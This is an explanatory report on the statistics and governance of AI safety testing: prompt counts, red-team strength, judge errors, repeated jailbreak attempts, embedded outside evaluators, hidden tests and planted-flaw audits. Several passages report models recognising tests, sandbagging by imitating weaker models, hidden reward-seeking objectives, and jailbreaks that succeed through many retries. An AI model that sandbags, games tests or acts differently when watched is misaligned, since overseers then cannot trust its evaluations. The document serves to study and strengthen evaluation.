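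Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. In a 520-prompt test to distinguish a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 0.5% rate, it carries about 1.4 times as much information. But both results favour the lower rate, because a model would give about five harmful answers on average at 1% and about 2.6 at 0.5%. If the choice is instead between a rate of one in 100,000 and half that, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate, while a clean result lowers them by only about 0.3%.

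### Why a skilled red team can be worth thousands of prompts

A fixed list of prompts is weak evidence about rare harms because even an unsafe model will answer nearly all of them safely. Skilled attackers can make the test results of safe and unsafe models differ much more. Suppose a red team would succeed against 90% of models with a particular weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. If it attacks a model and fails, the odds that the model has the weakness fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. If a second red team works independently and also fails, the odds fall by a factor of 81 in total.

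These success rates are invented, but they show why a high attack success rate isn't enough to make a team's failure strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If a team succeeds against 90% of weak models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure cuts the odds that the model is weak by only a third. Five such failures provide less evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team.

A developer can find out how good a red team is by testing it on a model known to have the weakness the team is looking for. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against those models. Without that figure, an outsider can't tell whether an attack failed because the model is safe or because the red team is poor.

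A rule that counts prompts would also reward the wrong kind of effort. A red teamer who sends 100 messages, each based on the model's last reply, has made one attempt, but the rule would count this as the same amount of testing as pasting in 100 unrelated questions.

### When prompts are too similar

The arithmetic assumes that each test is independent, but people often write benchmarks by rewording a modest number of templates. If a model refuses one version of a question, it will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this approximately by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. If AdvBench's 520 prompts averaged 25 per template with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor would be 3.4. The prompts would then count as only about 153 independent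 ones, too few to rule out a 1% harm rate even if none of them produced harm.

Developers can also confuse counts of prompts with counts of answers. For its 2023 report on Claude 2, which Kaur cites, Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts and collected five answers to each. It counted four prompts (1.2%) as producing a response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can't work out from this what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

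### When the test doesn't resemble real use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) explains a mathematical limit on testing a system only by its outputs. Its example is a self-driving car that is tested almost entirely on dry roads and then sold to someone who lives where it snows.

Suppose two cars behave identically except in snow, where one always drives safely and the other always fails. If snow makes up 0.1% of test conditions, 100 random tests have a 90% chance of including none. Both cars would then get the same results, even though a customer who drives only in snow would be safe in one and certain to experience a failure in the other. Srivastava's formula implies that any estimate of that customer's risk will be off by at least 23 percentage points on average in the worst case.

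The tester can solve this problem by testing snow separately, but only if snow is on the list. Srivastava's other example is a chatbot tested on prompts with little abusive language, although some of its users write abusively all the time. Where testers can't identify the conditions that trigger harm, Srivastava recommends other safeguards, such as limits built into the system, inspection of the model's internals and monitoring after release.

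Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks to 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. They may still be good tests of deliberate misuse, since attackers don't write like ordinary users either, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

Many recent models can recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues noted, so test results are an even weaker guide to how models behave in use.

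### Mistakes by the judge

If a judge (a person or a model) misses half of all harmful answers, a 1% harm rate looks like 0.5%, and ruling it out takes 598 clean tests instead of 299. False alarms cause more trouble when harm is rare. In 300,000 tests of a model with a harm rate of one in 100,000, about three answers would be harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless answers would add about 300 false alarms, and someone would have to read all the flagged answers to find the three harmful ones.

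Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a judge can also make equally safe systems look different. In their example, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. For the first system, it flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore want evaluators to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

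Some of the prompts may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one study that counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as an attempt to break companies' rules. They found that answering only one of the study's ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A model could therefore look unsafe because it gave helpful answers to the other nine.

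### One try or 392

Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared two kinds of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The first had a success rate of 89% and the second 31%. But the researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the first method and picked the one that looked most harmful, while they generated only one answer with the second. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

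Chouldechova and colleagues also tried repeating harmful requests without a jailbreak. With the model set to give more random answers, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model reached 88%, though with a slightly different judge. A rule that sets a maximum attack success rate would therefore have to state how many tries each attack gets.

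Real attackers can try as often as they like unless someone stops them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

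Harmless rewording also affected the risk. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700. A tester who asked the original question even 10,000 times would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

Requiring models to be right consistently across repeated tries also lowers scores on tests unrelated to safety. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in groups of four close variations. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variations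 in a group.

The Google researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so its scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, but they do show how much a pass rate can depend on whether a model has to succeed once or every time. Safety usually calls for the stricter standard. For example, a meal planner that remembers a child's nut allergy in 97 conversations out of 100 isn't safe for that child.

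### Learning more from fewer tests

Kaur's limits apply to tests that record only whether an answer was harmful. Researchers who can look inside a model can sometimes estimate very small probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a harmful answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights and still depends on the judge.

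Another approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it hadn't yet produced one, and used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set of prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a large margin of error, but simply finding no harmful answers to 900 prompts would provide no estimate of the highest risk among 90,000. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use.

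Some severe harms are easier to rule out because an AI agent would have to complete several steps to cause them. Phuong and colleagues tested two Gemini models on a task relevant to whether an agent could spread copies of itself. They divided the task into four steps and started each model ten times from each step. Every run failed. Ten failures at one step are weak evidence, since a model might still succeed there a quarter of the time, but it has to succeed at all four steps to complete the task. If a model's chance of success at each step doesn't depend on what happened before, its 40 failures imply, with 97.5% confidence, that it would complete all four in a row less than once in about 16,600 tries.

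Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, used the same results to work out what happens when an agent keeps trying. If every failure sends it back to the start, the 40 clean runs show that its chance of finishing within 169 attempts at individual steps is at most 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the runs support that limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent has no other route to its goal and does no better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points. They would be far too optimistic if the agent discovered one trick that worked at every step.

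### Which harms a minimum number could govern

A numeric minimum suits harms that would be fairly common in a bad model, easy for a judge to recognise and tolerable at a low rate. Examples might include a shopping assistant getting a returns policy wrong or a chatbot being ruder to older customers. For each such harm, a regulator could require 299 test prompts with no failures, or 473 with at most one, and explain exactly what the number is meant to rule out.

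The number of prompts needed rises quickly if the regulator also wants broad coverage. Ruling out a 1% rate in each of six risk categories would take 1,794 independent prompts. Doing the same for all 1,620 combinations in the earlier example would take 484,380.

For severe harms, the tolerable rate is usually far below the lowest rate a test of this size can rule out. If the meal planner's advice on fasting could kill someone, a rate of one in 1,000 would be much too high, but a planner with that rate would pass a test of 299 prompts about 74% of the time.

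Severe harms aren't always rare. A model with no safeguards might help almost everyone who asked it about biological weapons, and a handful of prompts would reveal that. A regulator could sensibly require such a test and block any model that failed, but a pass wouldn't prove that a model is safe. If a model gave no help on 299 prompts about biological weapons, that would show only that it probably helps less than 1% of the time, and someone trying to build a weapon could ask hundreds of times. To show that the model is safe enough to release, the developer would need other evidence, such as failed attacks by a red team that had already broken a model known to have the weakness being tested for, or safeguards that work even if the model gives a harmful answer.

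## Which rules make a coverage requirement harder to game?

An AI regulator that set a numeric coverage target would also need rules about how developers may reach it, like those Arregui wants for space software. These rules would specify who writes the tests, who runs them, what the developer knows beforehand and what happens after release. No single rule prevents every kind of gaming, and some of the best evidence for these rules comes from medicine, factories and cars.

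### Fix the hazards before the tests

A developer that can revise its tests after seeing the results can drop the questions its model did badly on, or merge them into a category where the model did well. A rule can block this by requiring the developer to file its list of hazards, its tests and its scoring method before anyone runs the tests.

Medical researchers have tried this on a large scale. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Researchers then had to register in advance which outcome they would judge a treatment by, and only 2 of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit. Other things changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but the earlier researchers' freedom to choose an outcome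 afterwards very likely explains part of it.

The list should start from the harms a system could cause. Majumdar and colleagues want the people planning a system to state, before designing it, what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do". For the meal planner, that might include designing a week-long fast. A tester can write prompts from that statement without knowing anything about the model.

A list of hazards fixed in January may be out of date by June, so a sensible rule would let developers add hazards at any time but make them justify removals. The rule would still fail if the developer wrote the list alone and left out fasting from the start.

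### Assessors the developer doesn't choose

An outside assessor can add the missing hazard, write harder questions and grade the answers strictly. But the assessor may hesitate to do so if the developer pays them and can hire someone else next year.

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues (2013) found that auditors often reported pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment with 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random to some of them, paid those auditors from a central fund, had other engineers repeat some of the readings, and later tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things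 at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

A companion to the European space software standard also calls for an independent third party to verify and validate the most critical software, though the customer may accept a separate team within the supplier's organisation.

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access, but the companies still choose the evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decides what belongs in those categories. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity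 in the company they assess. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, whom banks can't choose. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report.

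Outside reviewers can spot a misleading number even with limited access. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. According to the private report, the true figure could plausibly have exceeded two, though Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement may well have been accurate, but readers couldn't tell how close the figure was to two.

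Redaction is the main weakness. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could say where the redactions mattered, and it included a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The public therefore had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement but still much weaker than being able to check the evidence.

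OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff get six weeks. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't hear about a gap in testing those models, even if it were the worst one.

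Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also bar Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

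Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agrees, but he is glad OpenAI is running the pilot at all, since nobody forced it to.

Access also affects what an assessor can count. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model shortly before release misses risks that arise before that, while the company is using the model internally. A developer could report 100% coverage for the model it sells without testing the more powerful one its engineers use.

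Independent assessors also need good methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks. An assessor can confirm that a developer ran every test on the list without knowing whether they were the right tests.

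### Tests the developer hasn't seen

Hidden tests stop a developer from training its model on the answers, and renewing them limits the damage if they leak. SWE-bench Verified shows the risk of using a fixed public test. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and OpenAI found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

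OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models didn't reliably solve and found faulty tests in at least 59% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. A model that remembered the published solution could pass those tests while a better programmer failed them. This could happen without anyone cheating, because the problems and their solutions were on the public web, where developers collect training data.

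New questions can show how much a model has memorised. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little sign of memorisation. A regulator could ask for scores on both old and new questions and investigate any large difference.

Someone has to keep writing new questions, and if these are harder than the old ones, a model can appear to have become less safe. An assessor can check for this by giving both sets to an older model that hasn't changed.

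Keeping test questions secret can also fail. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI, which had funded its FrontierMath benchmark, had access to most of the unpublished problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was holding back a separate set. Even without such access, a developer can usually read an assessor's prompts in its own server logs. A hidden question is therefore safest if the assessor uses it only once. Publishing it afterwards lets outsiders look for faulty grading like that in SWE-bench Verified.

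### Planted flaws

A regulator can test an assessor by giving it a model with a known defect and seeing whether it finds the defect. A developer can test its red team the same way.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, describes an exercise of this kind. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the software that scores AI answers would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send it prompts as a customer would, didn't. The result supports Apollo's case for deeper access, though one model and four teams are not much evidence.

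Investigators did worse in a later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify the underperformers but couldn't do so reliably. Judging by answers alone failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. A regulator who knew this would put less trust in an assessor who used the same methods and reported no sandbagging.

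The exercise needs enough flaws that an assessor is unlikely to do well by luck. An assessor with an even chance of finding each flaw would find at least four out of five 19% of the time, but at least 16 out of 20 only 0.6% of the time. The exercise also needs some models without flaws, because otherwise an assessor who always reported a flaw would get a perfect score. Building these models is expensive, and assessors may learn to look only for the kinds of flaw that people tend to plant.

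A cheaper option is to choose assessors by their past results. Kennedy and colleagues picked the red teamers for their conference exercise from the 30 highest scorers in the earlier public one. This finds the best attackers available, but it doesn't show what share of the flaws they miss, because nobody knows how many flaws exist.

### A floor for every category

China's pooled 90% threshold lets strong results in one category hide weak results in another. A separate minimum for each category would prevent this. The argument for this rule is mostly arithmetic, as is its main drawback, that good models would fail more often because they would have more minimums to meet.

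Suppose a regulator requires 299 tests with no harmful answers in each of six categories. A model that gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time would pass all six only about 17% of the time. The regulator could instead require 773 tests per category and allow up to three harmful answers in each. This rule would be just as strict on a model with a 1% harm rate, but the model with the 0.1% rate would pass all six about 95% of the time. The total number of tests would rise from 1,794 to 4,638.

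A rule that limits harmful answers also needs to limit refusals, as the Chinese standard does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that no single metric is reliable enough to track how far AI has taken over AI research, but that several can make up for one another's weaknesses.

### Checks in real use

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

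Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose this by driving three diesel cars on roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it harder to blame the equipment or road testing itself for the Volkswagens' high readings.

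The problem went beyond one company. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that had commissioned the West Virginia tests, reported that 15 new diesels built to Europe's latest standard emitted on average about seven times its nitrogen oxide limit on the road. Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have also had to pass a road test. The drive includes town, country and motorway sections, and the town section must meet the limit by itself, so low emissions on the motorway can't offset high emissions in town. The first road limit for nitrogen oxides was looser than the laboratory one, at 2.1 times its level.

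Later measurements, including some from roadside sensors, showed that diesels approved under the road test emitted much lower levels of nitrogen oxides than earlier ones. But any defined test leaves something out. In 2020 the campaign group Transport & Environment reported that two new diesels released up to 1,000 times their normal number of particles while their filters cleaned themselves, which the official limits didn't cover. In 2022 the EU's highest court considered Volkswagen software that fully controlled emissions only between 15 and 33°C, although much of Europe is below 15°C for much of the year. The court ruled that this software was also a defeat device.

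For AI, a road test could mean sending prompts through ordinary customer accounts or grading a sample of real conversations. AI may need such a test even more than cars did, because Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, whereas a language model can learn to recognise one without anybody intending it. The drawbacks are that users lose some privacy and that any harm the check finds has already reached someone. Somebody must also act on the results. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" without a process for tracking problems and verifying the fixes.

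### An illustrative rule for dangerous diet advice

The following rule is an invented example. It applies to a meal planner sold in nine languages and covers one category of harm, dangerous dieting advice.

- **Hazard list:** The regulator names five hazards: long fasts, very low-calorie diets, dieting during pregnancy, dieting by children, and dieting while taking diabetes medicine. The developer may add hazards before testing but can't merge or remove any.
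- **Minimum sample:** An assessor writes 1,000 test conversations for each hazard, spread evenly across the nine languages, with no more than five based on the same template.
- **Hidden share:** The developer can practise on 200 of each 1,000. The assessor keeps the other 800 secret, uses them once and then publishes them.
- **Floor:** The planner may give at most three dangerous answers in the 800 hidden conversations for each hazard.
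- **Account of gaps:** The developer lists what nobody tested, such as conversations that continue for weeks, and explains why.

The regulator chooses the assessor from a pool of people who have done well at finding planted flaws, and pays them from a fee charged to all developers. After release, the assessor also grades a sample of real conversations.

If the results are independent and the grading is accurate, a planner that gives dangerous advice 1% of the time on one hazard has about a 4% chance of meeting the floor for that hazard. A planner that does so 0.1% of the time on each of the five hazards has about a 96% chance of passing the whole test.

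| Attack on the rule | What blocks it | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests without reading the answers | The assessor grades them | Honest grading mistakes |
| Write easy or repetitive prompts | The assessor writes them, with a limit per template | Prompts unlike those of real users |
| Merge or drop hazards | The regulator's list | Arguments about what counts as "very low-calorie" |
| Train on the test | The hidden conversations | Leaks |
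| Offset a bad hazard with a good one | The floor for each hazard | Offsetting one language with another |
| Retake the test until lucky | Nothing | The whole attack |
| Refuse every question about food | Nothing | The whole attack |
| Behave better when tested | Checks on real conversations | Harm before the checks find it |
| Work only on the listed hazards | The account of gaps, in part | Hazards nobody has thought of |

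Two of these attacks, retaking the test and refusing to answer, defeat the rule as written. A developer whose planner has a 1% failure rate on one hazard and is safe on the others would have about a 35% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The regulator could require every attempt to go on record, and two passes in a row after any failure. This planner would then pass each retake less than 0.2% of the time, but the assessor would have to write twice as many conversations. To keep a planner from passing by refusing to answer, the assessor could add harmless questions, such as how to eat more vegetables, and limit how many the planner may decline.

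A floor for each hazard still averages across languages, so it can miss failures concentrated in one language. Each hazard has about 89 hidden conversations in Portuguese. If the planner gave dangerous advice about fasting in 3% of Portuguese conversations and never in the other languages, it would still have about a 72% chance of meeting the floor for fasting. A separate floor for each language would catch more of these failures, but to rule out a 1% failure rate in each language, the assessor would need about nine times as many conversations.

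The rule is also too weak for the worst harms it lists. A planner that gave dangerous advice to one pregnant user in 333 would meet the floor for pregnancy about 78% of the time. A regulator who found that rate unacceptable would have to require something besides the test, such as a filter that refers pregnant users to a midwife or doctor instead of giving them a diet.

Even with all of these rules in place, a new dieting trend could go untested. If users began asking the planner to arrange their meals around a new weight-loss injection, none of the 5,000 conversations would mention it. The assessor would probably notice only when those questions appeared in the sample of real conversations.
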